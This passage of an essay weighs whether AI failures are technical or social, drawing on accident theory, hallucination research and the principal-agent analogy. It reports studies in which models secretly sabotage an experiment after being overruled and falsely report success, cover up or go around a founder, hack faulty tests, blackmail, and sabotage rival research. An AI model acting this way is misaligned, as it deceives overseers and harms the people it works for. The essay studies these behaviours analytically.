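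New scenarios, such as those Lynch and colleagues wrote, partly avoid this problem. In one, an agent on a fictional research project objects to an experiment because it would stop an AI model from saying that it withdraws its consent, and the project lead overrules the agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. In one of the secret cases, it told the team that the work had finished successfully. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs combined. Many of those ten interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of its 20 runs.

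These figures are a poor basis for ranking models. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by searching for failures, mostly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and other models might fail in a version adapted to them. Also, with only twenty runs, a model that sabotaged the experiment one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of showing no sabotage.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test made little visible difference. In a comment on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about similar tests, a reader pointed out that awareness of a test sometimes made models safer and sometimes less safe, and that sabotage became less common after phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" were removed from the prompt. These phrases give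 a model no new power, but they sound like the start of a story about AI, which again suggests that writing about AI is part of the cause.

Human writing contains a precedent for almost anything an agent might do, so "it copied people" is a weak explanation of any particular choice. Another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios involves Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 that he does not want to discuss with investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted a reply to an investor that left out the payment, then removed the payment from a company file, but refused to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved it. In another run, the same model told the company's lawyer what it had found and warned the investors without Marcus's knowledge. Some employees have covered up for their bosses and others have reported them, so both runs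 resemble things that people do, and Marcus could not have used that resemblance to predict what the model would do.

How often models cheat also varies widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures this on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The rate for Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model, was 8.0%. Developers do not publish their full training text, so this is not a clean variation test. But their models all train on much of the same human writing, and one model's text seems unlikely to have contained nearly eighty times as much cheating as another's.

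## If people build and deploy AI, is every technical failure social in the end?

Some models cheat much more than others, perhaps because companies train them differently. But people at those companies chose the training, and a critic can say something similar about every failure described so far. Someone decided to compress the invented city's welfare model, to put every CoinRun coin on the right, and to fill Claude's safety training with conversations. People also choose which tests a system has to pass and when it goes on sale. The critic concludes that a purely technical risk is an abstraction that engineers reach only by ignoring these choices.

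This objection is harder to refute than the inheritance thesis because it relies only on the fact that people made decisions, which nobody disputes. The critic doesn't have to show that any pattern passed from society into a system.

### Courts, pilots and the limits of a good component

Programmers use "abstraction" for the habit of treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit misleads people who try to build fair software. Fairness belongs to a court or a hiring process, they say, and calling the tool inside it fair is a category error. They describe five traps:

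- In the framing trap, designers model the software but not the people who act on its output.
- In the portability trap, they move a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold.
- In the formalism trap, they replace a contested idea such as fairness with a formula.
- In the ripple effect trap, they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- In the solutionism trap, they never ask whether the problem needs technology at all.

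Their main example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A developer may guarantee that the score keeps racial disparities below some limit, but judges don't follow such scores consistently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool recommends detaining 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges detain everyone the tool recommends detaining, but in the second group they also detain 10 of the 80 people it would release. The detention rates are then 20% and 30%, although the software did what its developer promised.

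Selbst and colleagues are right that the judges cause this disparity and that an engineer who examined only the software would miss it. But they also write that technologies "only appear to be distinct and tractable" because technology always involves social actors, which doesn't follow. One of their examples is the mobile phone, which needs batteries and chargers as well as phone companies and regulators. If a phone goes dead because its battery is flat, the regulator didn't cause the failure, even though the phone couldn't work without a regulator. The extreme version of causal parity makes the same mistake about genes and the other causes of development.

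In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) extend the criticism from fairness research to AI safety and robotics. They argue that researchers in each field redefine a social danger as a problem their own methods can handle, and thereby claim authority over it.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a more practical argument based on system safety, a branch of engineering that manages hazards across machines, staff and rules together. It relies heavily on the work of Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers. In this approach, safety is a property of a whole system, while reliability can be a property of one component. High reliability is not enough for safety, because a very accurate face-recognition system can help its owners persecute people. It is also not necessary for safety. Weather models sometimes mislead airlines, but a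 wrong forecast seldom causes an accident because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

This seems right, but it makes technical mechanisms more important. Airlines can prepare pilots for bad forecasts because they know roughly how forecasts go wrong. Someone who supervised the Go program KataGo by watching its estimated chance of winning would often have had almost no warning that it was about to lose to the adversary. To design a useful check, the supervisor would have to know that the program has trouble with ring-shaped groups of stones.

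Leading members of the sociotechnical school accept the need for both technical and social knowledge. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson complained that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They wrote that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. But later that year, Lazar told a Stanford meeting that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power, according to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024).

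At the same meeting, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Mennell drew a social conclusion from a theorem. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that if a system optimises a score that omits some of what a person cares about, the result can eventually become arbitrarily bad for that person, because the system takes resources from whatever the score omits. For example, if the invented city's scheduling software is scored only on how long families wait, it will keep moving staff away from the pensioners' desk. Hadfield-Mennell concluded that groups whom developers ignore may not only miss out on the benefits of AI but end up worse off than before, so more kinds of people should take part in developing it. Some of the audience doubted that the theorem's assumptions fit real systems, but the case for including the pensioners still rests partly on how optimisation works.

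### Does better alignment make anyone safer?

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) warns colleagues that no field of research is certain to help humanity however others apply it. He includes technical alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, since an obedient system can do great damage if it obeys the wrong person.

Critch's claim is about whether a technique benefits humanity, which is a separate question from whether it works. An obedient system that helps a criminal may cause as much suffering as a disobedient one that ignores an honest owner, but better alignment would help only in the second case.

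Casper, another AI researcher, argues in an online post that safety is a never-ending institutional task. He points out that engineers have practically solved the alignment of nuclear technology, since power stations and bombs reliably produce energy and destroy cities as intended, yet the world remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. Similarly, aligned AI would ensure safety only if the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe and everyone in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. Casper would therefore prioritize stronger government, more transparency and better preparation for disasters.

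Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied in the comments that hardly anyone in his field thinks alignment would be sufficient, though he does think it is necessary. Without it, he argued, people would keep building more powerful systems that were indifferent to human survival, because those systems would be profitable. Byrnes compared the problem to research on dangerous viruses. Some laboratories work without adequate precautions, but that doesn't make inventing better ones a waste of time. He thinks some people should develop the precautions while others persuade laboratories to use them.

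Casper replied that he thinks existing alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough, and that leading companies focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies. So the two men disagree largely about a technical fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage in the tests by Lynch and colleagues counts somewhat against Casper's view, though most of the other models tested did not secretly sabotage anything.

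Casper also thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely to start with people who were following the best safety practices of their time, and he cites the history of engineering disasters. Researchers who study those disasters disagree about this more than he implies.

### The aircraft that passed its tests

Until the late 1970s, explaining accidents was mostly a job for engineers. The sociologist Barry Turner then noticed that people had ignored warnings before many disasters, and others began to ask why. One was Diane Vaughan, who studied the space shuttle Challenger. It broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described how engineers and managers had gradually come to accept seal damage on earlier flights as normal, which she called the normalisation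 of deviance. The cold made the seals fail, but Vaughan's history explains why the shuttle was launched that morning. On her account the organisation had warnings, so in principle it could have prevented the disaster.

Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents give no usable warning. They happen in systems that are both complex (their parts interact in unexpected ways) and tightly coupled (trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in). A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the collapse of one department won't immediately bring down another. A nuclear power station is both. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a blocked filter let moisture into the wrong place, backup valves were shut, a tag hid the light that would have shown this, and a relief valve jammed while its indicator gave a false reading. Each fault was trivial, but the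 operators could not work out what was happening in time.

A large system has so many possible coincidences of this kind that at least one can be likely even when each is very improbable. Suppose there are a billion possible combinations of small faults, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs that year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. Better management might make each fault rarer, but Perrow thought that the only complete protection was not to build such systems. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) object that work in this area defines key concepts vaguely and confuses reliability with safety.

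Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, adds what he calls epistemic accidents, which happen because engineers held a reasonable belief that was false. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands in April 1988 when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore off, leaving passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, had fallen to her death.

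Boeing's engineers had prepared for a torn fuselage by dividing the metal skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open a small flap and safely release the pressure. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. The engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number they expected in an aircraft's working life, and found no major cracks.

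But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and made short flights in salty air, and poor bonding had let salt water in between its metal sheets. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to contain. Engineers knew such cracks existed but believed none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections.

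Downer calls this an "extra-social" explanation because even a well-run organisation has to rely on beliefs that may be false. People chose the test conditions, as a critic could point out, but no laboratory can test every combination of age, climate and manufacturing fault, and another company with the same evidence would probably have made similar choices.

One accident is limited evidence. The official investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme, although the airline protested that it had complied with the rules. Downer grants that some readers will prefer a more conventional explanation, but says his argument rests on logic and the case only illustrates it. He also thinks that many accidents, perhaps most, come from organisational errors. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he treats the 2024 door-plug blowout on an Alaska Airlines 737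 as a simple, preventable mistake. So Casper may well be right that most catastrophes involve bad practice, though not that good practice would be enough.

Epistemic accidents should be more common where designs are new. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. KataGo's weakness fits Downer's description well, because KataGo had beaten strong players for years and nobody had a reason to suspect the weakness. Epistemic accidents also tend to recur until someone finds the false belief. In 1954 two Comet airliners crashed within four months because their square windows concentrated stress in the metal. The many copies of an AI model share its faults, as aircraft of one design do.

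### A model that has read only the truth

Hallucination, in which a language model produces fluent but false statements, supports the critic's case better than metal fatigue does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it partly by mathematics and partly by how researchers score tests.

Their mathematical argument assumes that every statement in the training text is true. This is a removal test on paper, because a model can't have copied its errors from a text that contains none. Kalai and colleagues then compare writing true statements with a task that is in some sense easier, which is to recognise them. Imagine showing the model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them randomly chosen falsehoods. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

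error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − v − δ

Here the error rate is how often the model's own statements are false, and the misclassification rate is how often it accepts a falsehood or rejects a truth. The term v is the largest number of acceptable answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the model's miscalibration, or how far its confidence differs from the actual frequencies around that threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if a model were generally overconfident, scaling its probabilities down could reduce its loss.

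Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. Suppose the model has no information about the birthdays of 20% of the people. It treats all dates alike for them, so it misclassifies about half of the statements about them, or 10% of all statements. Twice that is 20%. Each question has two acceptable answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so v is only about half a percentage point. A well-calibrated model will therefore give false birthdays at least 19% of the time.

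Developers can estimate the share of unknown facts from the training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday facts would probably concern people the text has not mentioned. The model has learned how often people state birthdays, but for these people it can only invent a date.

"True" has a narrow meaning in this kind of mathematics. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the framework, a fact is a statement that the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if its output includes a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. This is a poor general definition of falsehood, but it suits this question because it counts only the errors that training adds.

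Real text contains errors too, and models repeat some of them, so those errors are inherited from society. Other hallucinations occur because a model is badly suited to its task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. V3 may have struggled because language models receive the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as letters. If the two models learned from similar text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference between them is technical.

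The bound covers models that have only been through pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Post-training could teach it to do so, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with 10% confidence in an answer then earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If the test deducted one point for each error, the same guess would earn an average of 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8 points.

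Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Both answer 700 correctly and have 10% confidence in their best guess on each of the other 300. The model that responds "I don't know" to those 300 scores 700, while the one that guesses gives about 270 wrong answers and scores about 730. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guesser would score only about 460. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know."

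They propose that each question include the confidence a model should have before it answers. If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a wrong answer must lose t/(1 − t) points for answering to be worthwhile only above a threshold of t. At a 90% threshold, the penalty is 9 points, so a model with exactly 90% confidence would on average gain 0.9 points and lose 0.9, the same result as not answering.

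Hallucination is therefore a mixed risk. Researchers' marking habits are a social convention, and Kalai and colleagues call their remedy "socio-technical". Many school exams also reward guessing, so this part of the problem is old. But changing the marking would not supply facts the model lacks, such as a person's birthday, and someone who studied only the marking could not predict that false answers would be concentrated on facts that appear once in the training text.

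### Cheating as a group habit

A pattern can also be social without people taking part. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents working on programming problems. One of the tests for each problem was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code that failed, or break its instructions by writing code that produced the answer needed to pass the faulty test.

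Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier code and whether it had been accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The agents' weights were the same throughout, so a company that tested them one at a time would have badly underestimated the risk.

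Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. This comparison is weaker than the others, because chance decided which agents had a cheating neighbour only where Vaid had planted the cheater. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

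This looks like the normalisation of deviance at Challenger, where an accepted violation became the standard for everyone else. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission. If so, the failure would be inherited from society, because their training text is full of people who follow a group and human raters reward models for being agreeable. Vaid found good evidence that approval mattered. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying of the same cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read one sentence telling them that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams who had an empty record and did not get that sentence.

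The other explanation is that the agents found a method in the record. Every honest solution failed, and the cheat was working code that passed. Many agents copied cheats even though they could see that the cheats had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated. Language models readily adopt solutions that appear in their input, whether or not a teammate wrote them.

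Both explanations are probably partly true, but even the effect of approval doesn't prove that the agents were copying human conformity. Acceptance also predicts success, so a system that had learned only from rewards might repeat whatever had been accepted before. To tell which was happening, researchers would have to vary the agents' training, but Vaid varied only what the agents read during the task. Training clearly matters in some way, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

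### Who answers for a technical failure

The critic is right that people can be responsible for a failure whatever its mechanism. Dobbe objects to official language about "unintended harms" from malfunctioning AI because it leaves unclear whose intentions matter. An ordinary user can't be expected to spot a fault that the developer already knows about. He borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on people who had little control over an automated system. If the invented city's chatbot makes up a deadline for a rare benefit, the clerk who passes it on to a claimant could be blamed this way, even though the developer and the city both had reason to know that chatbots invent such things.

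Downer sees the opposite danger, that companies will call their accidents unavoidable to escape blame. His theory limits this excuse, because an epistemic accident depends on a reasonable belief, and the belief stops being reasonable once investigators have shown that it is false. Before 1988, an inspector who saw no great danger in small cracks along a row of rivets was following the best engineering knowledge of the time, but one who took the same view a few years later would have been negligent. Discovering a technical mechanism can therefore increase people's responsibility, because they can now foresee the harm.

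The critic's argument does not help us find that mechanism. Inspectors who knew only that people had built and approved the 737 would have had no reason to check the rivets, and the cracks would have joined up no matter who owned the airline. The city council may be right to dismiss the official who bought the chatbot, but a replacement chatbot trained and tested in the same way will also make up deadlines for benefits that its training text hardly mentions.

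## What goes wrong when a new technical problem is read as an old social one?

Investigators usually compare an unfamiliar failure with a familiar one. They often compare AI alignment with the principal–agent problem from economics, in which one person (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent). For example, shareholders rely on managers, and voters rely on ministers. Agents have their own interests and usually know more about the work than the principal does, so the principal cannot simply trust them or check everything they do.

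Lawyers use the comparison too. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes principal–agent theory and the law of agency as "robust analytic frameworks" for many of the challenges AI agents raise. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply it to liability when someone delegates a task to a language model. The comparison works well for liability because it directs attention to who gave the task to whom. It is less reliable for explaining why a system misbehaves or predicting how badly it will.

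### The price of not seeing

Suppose a project pays its owner €100,000 if it succeeds. It succeeds 50% of the time if the manager is idle and 80% of the time if the manager works hard. Hard work costs the manager the equivalent of €6,000. An owner who could see the work would pay €6,000 for it and keep €74,000 on average.

If the owner can see only the result, she has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises the chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points, so it is worth the manager's trouble only if the bonus is at least €20,000. The manager then earns €16,000 on average, which is €10,000 more than the work costs. Economists call this extra an agency rent. The owner keeps €64,000, still more than the €50,000 she could expect from an idle manager with no bonus. (A manager with savings could instead buy the project for up to €74,000 and keep whatever it earned, and would then work hard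 without supervision.)

### Gaps in contracts and gaps in rewards

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function with an employment contract. An ideal contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

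Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook some circumstances, or decide to release a system now and improve the reward later. Sometimes they know what they want but have no technique for teaching it, a problem similar to that of a contract term no court could verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so researchers should look for the best incomplete reward.

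The comparison also yields useful advice about what to reward. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for a measurable task can draw effort away from one that nobody can measure. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to base their pay on test scores. Likewise, if the invented city can count how many claims an AI agent closes but can't measure how well it explains decisions, it may do better to reward the number closed only weakly, or not at all.

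Another piece of their advice is much harder to apply to AI. A principal who can't write a good contract may do best to sell the business to the agent, as the owner could with a wealthy manager. For an AI system, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this to mean giving it the true human utility function, a complete account of what people value. Developers don't have such an account, and if they did, they could write a good contract and would have little need of the advice.

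### A twelve-year-old king

The economist Robin Hanson used the comparison to argue that fears about AI are exaggerated. In his 2019 Overcoming Bias blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he replied to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expected people to lose control gradually, as machines pursued easily measured goals and some systems came to seek influence for themselves.

Hanson thinks it plausible that agency rents and losses grow roughly in step with the value of the work. If the owner's project became ten times as large, the manager's rent would rise to €100,000, but the owner would keep €640,000. Economists have found that many things make agents harder to manage, such as hidden information, noisy results, and easy coordination between agents. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly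 rational agents, and the losses in them are still modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king would be worse off with clever ministers.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson reply that economists have hardly studied cases where the principal reasons less well than the agent. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers on such cases. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take.

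This second assumption matters to the owner's calculation. Suppose the manager can also do something she has never thought of, which would cost her €500,000. If there is a 3% chance that he does it, her average loss is €15,000, more than the €14,000 she gained by paying for hard work. Her original calculation left out this loss because it allowed the manager only two choices, to work or to be idle.

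Carlier and Davidson do not think this proves Christiano right. They point out that his story needs only ordinary rents, which AI systems would save up and later use to gain influence. Agency theory measures what an agent takes from the job but not what the agent does with it afterwards. If a servant saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, for example, the shooting doesn't count as an agency rent.

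In the comments, Hanson objected that he had only put the burden of proof on those who think AI is radically different, and that critics can attack the assumptions of any theory. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it caused much of the trouble. His reply was fair at the time, but the burden of proof only determines who must provide evidence, and experiments on AI systems have since provided a good deal of it.

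Hanson's argument is also about typical losses, but a commenter on Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, wrote that the real worry was whether at least one powerful AI would turn dangerous. More capable agents might achieve more overall and still do more damage when they fail.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers form an AI system's dispositions through training, whereas a shareholder hires a manager whose character took decades to form. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield notice this difference and describe the relationship between designer and system as cooperative in principle, since the designer sets the goal. They add that a conflict arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want.

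Even that doesn't cover the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin although its reward was correct. A human employee who neglected the coin would presumably gain something, such as an easier day, but the agent gained nothing. Agency theory is about how to pay for good behaviour when the agent's wishes are taken as given, whereas the developer needs to know how training produced the wish, if it is one.

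The comparison fits better when a company uses a model that someone else trained. Phelps and Ranson make this point in a 2023 study, summarised in a comment on Hanson's post, that tested two of OpenAI's models on a simple online shopping task. Both models overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for, but GPT-3.5 adapted more subtly to changes in who knew what, while the newer GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. Agency theory explains why hidden information should affect a self-interested agent, but not why it affected GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4.

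Another difference is that AI systems can be copied, and copies can share the same blind spots. Suppose a clerk misses a forged document 5% of the time, and a second clerk who checks the work also misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, one forgery in 400 gets past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first and the mistakes come from a shared blind spot, it could be one in 20. Christiano warned of a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. Copies can do this without the agreement that a king's ministers would need in order to conspire. They can also pass on traits in ways that people can't, as when a model picks up a preference for cats from lists of numbers that another model generated.

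Employers also rely on shared norms to fill the gaps in their instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that gets a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A worker paid per box will walk around the vase, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

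A general rule against disturbing things would not solve this. If the boxes held medical supplies that injured people urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless the patients considered it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think a robot needs to predict what the community around it would condemn, and to treat that predicted condemnation as a penalty.

This objection is weaker than it was in 2018, because today's language models have learned a great deal about what people condemn. But a model can learn a norm without giving it weight. One of the models that blackmailed Kyle wrote that its plan could count as blackmail, then went ahead with it. A manager can't assume that a rule the model has learned will restrain the model as it would restrain an employee with a reputation to lose.

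### What it costs to take the comparison too far

Someone who thinks of misconduct as a response to incentives will naturally try to change the incentives. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of AI agents with monitoring, prizes, sanctions and enforcement roles, so that obeying the rules becomes each agent's best choice. This may work for trading agents that learn to keep prices high together, a problem which a companion paper addresses.

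A fine for missing the coin would not fix the CoinRun agent, which Pierucci and colleagues also discuss, because the agent has fixed weights and was never trained to respond to fines. Scattering the coins in 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Pierucci and colleagues sensibly present their institutions as an addition to training. It would be a mistake to rely on those institutions for failures that have nothing to do with incentives.

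The comparison with human agents can also limit a forecast to things that people have done. When Anthropic's researchers gave a model a random name in place of Claude, it sabotaged a rival's cancer research much more often. The new name need not have changed any of the factors on Hanson's list. A forecaster who knew only the history of human agents would have had no reason to test the effect of a name, since employees don't usually turn to sabotage when they are called by a different one. Carlier and Davidson suggest looking at more extreme precedents, such as kings killed by their own guards. These may well be better than ordinary contracts for thinking about disasters, but the guards still had human motives.

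After the fact, a comparison with human vices can be made to fit opposite behaviors. Pierucci and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect keys and open chests in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, although only half were useful. Someone could call this hoarding, but the same person could have called it shirking if the agent had left useful keys on the floor. An explanation based on the training levels is easier to test. Every key was useful in those levels, so the agent never had a reason to stop collecting them. An agent trained with spare keys should therefore collect fewer useless ones, and a different result would count against the explanation.

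People who expect an old problem may also overlook measurements that only engineers would think to take. Economists assume that a manager's motives are hidden and look for outward signs of them. In a model by Michael Spence, employers can use education as a sign of ability, because studying is harder for less able people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a similar sign for AI. A robot that wants what its owner wants loses little by letting her overrule it, so its willingness to ask for her input might reveal how well aligned it is. They also note that a badly aligned robot could appear well aligned by asking only about matters on which it and its owner already agree.

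Engineers can look inside the robot. Pierucci and colleagues report a study that offered language models many pairs of outcomes and recorded their choices. The researchers fitted the choices to a formula that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome about 84% of the time. Larger models chose more consistently. The researchers could also recover the utilities with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activity inside the network. Shareholders cannot examine a manager's brain this way. A probe shows that a network contains information, but it takes further experiments to show whether that information affects what the model does. Someone who studied only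 the model's behavior would run neither the probes nor the experiments.

### Bicycles, texts and slot machines

Sociologists had a similar argument about older machines. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?* (1980), Winner described a theory he called the social determination of technology, which holds that the social or economic system around a device is what matters. He welcomed it as a "needed corrective" for people who study the effects of computers without asking who made them and why.

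Pinch and Bijker turned this idea into a method in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They held that social groups can see quite different things in the same object (interpretative flexibility) until the groups settle on one version (closure).

Their best-known example is the bicycle. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university notes, summarises what happened to the air-filled tyre. John Dunlop considered it the best cure for vibration, but few people liked it, and many found it ugly. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, but they accepted the tyre because it was faster, so it succeeded by solving a different problem from the one Dunlop had in mind.

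Air-filled tyres won because they were fast, so an engineer who thought they won by reducing vibration would have the history wrong. Cyclists decided that speed mattered, but that decision could not make the tyres fast.

Constructivists disagree about how much weight to give such facts. Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes mild constructivism, which accepts that technologies have effects of their own, from strong constructivism, which does not let the analyst explain a machine's success by how well it really works. Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar, both strong constructivists, compare a technology to a text that different people read in different ways. In their view, sociologists should study how one reading becomes accepted, without declaring any of them correct.

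In an article published in 1991 and again in 1993, Winner complained that constructivists had opened the "black box" of technology and found it empty. In Brey's summary, he made four criticisms:

- They study how people invent things and neglect the consequences.
- They leave out groups that had no say in the design.
- They overlook deeper cultural causes, and any dynamics that belong to the technology itself.
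- They avoid taking a moral or political position.

Brey thinks that only the third objection questions the constructivists' method, that the others are about its narrow scope, and that constructivists had begun to widen that scope by 1997. *The Social Construction of Technology* agrees that the original approach left differences in power between groups largely invisible. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* defends the constructivists and argues that Winner misunderstood their relativism and how judgement relates to action.

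The third criticism matters most for AI. A strong constructivist could write a good history of how Go players came to regard KataGo as superhuman. The same method would have difficulty explaining KataGo's losses to a program that amateurs can beat, because nearly everyone with an opinion about KataGo agreed that it was very strong, and the ring-of-stones strategy still beat it.

In *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*, Hutchby (2001) argues for a middle way against Grint and Woolgar. He borrows the psychologist James Gibson's idea of affordances, which are what an object's properties allow and prevent. Affordances depend partly on the user, since a low wall is a seat for an adult and an obstacle for a toddler, but nobody can walk through a wall by interpreting it as a doorway. A language model that receives instructions and letters in one stream affords prompt injection in the same sense.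 A stranger's letter can command the model whether the city thinks of it as a clerk or a filing system.

Denying that objects have effects can also be convenient for the people who sell them. *The politics of denying causal power to objects* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes an example from the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's book on machine gambling. In 2010, when critics were suggesting that slot machines contribute to addiction, the American Gaming Association published a paper called "Demystifying Slot Machines", which echoed the gun lobby's slogan that guns don't kill people. The claim that AI models only mirror society might be equally convenient for an AI company.

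### Political choices that look like faults

The opposite mistake is to treat a political choice as a technical fault. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) thinks that researchers, including himself, did this for about a decade. Like Farrell and Shalizi, who compare large models to bureaucracies, he wants to study the whole organization, not only the software it uses.

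Narayanan's first example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists showed in 2016 that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones, and many researchers then studied how to define and remove the disparity. Narayanan asks what people would have thought if there had been no disparity. Courts would still have been using the tool to help decide whether to jail people for crimes they had not committed, and whether a state should do that is a question about liberty.

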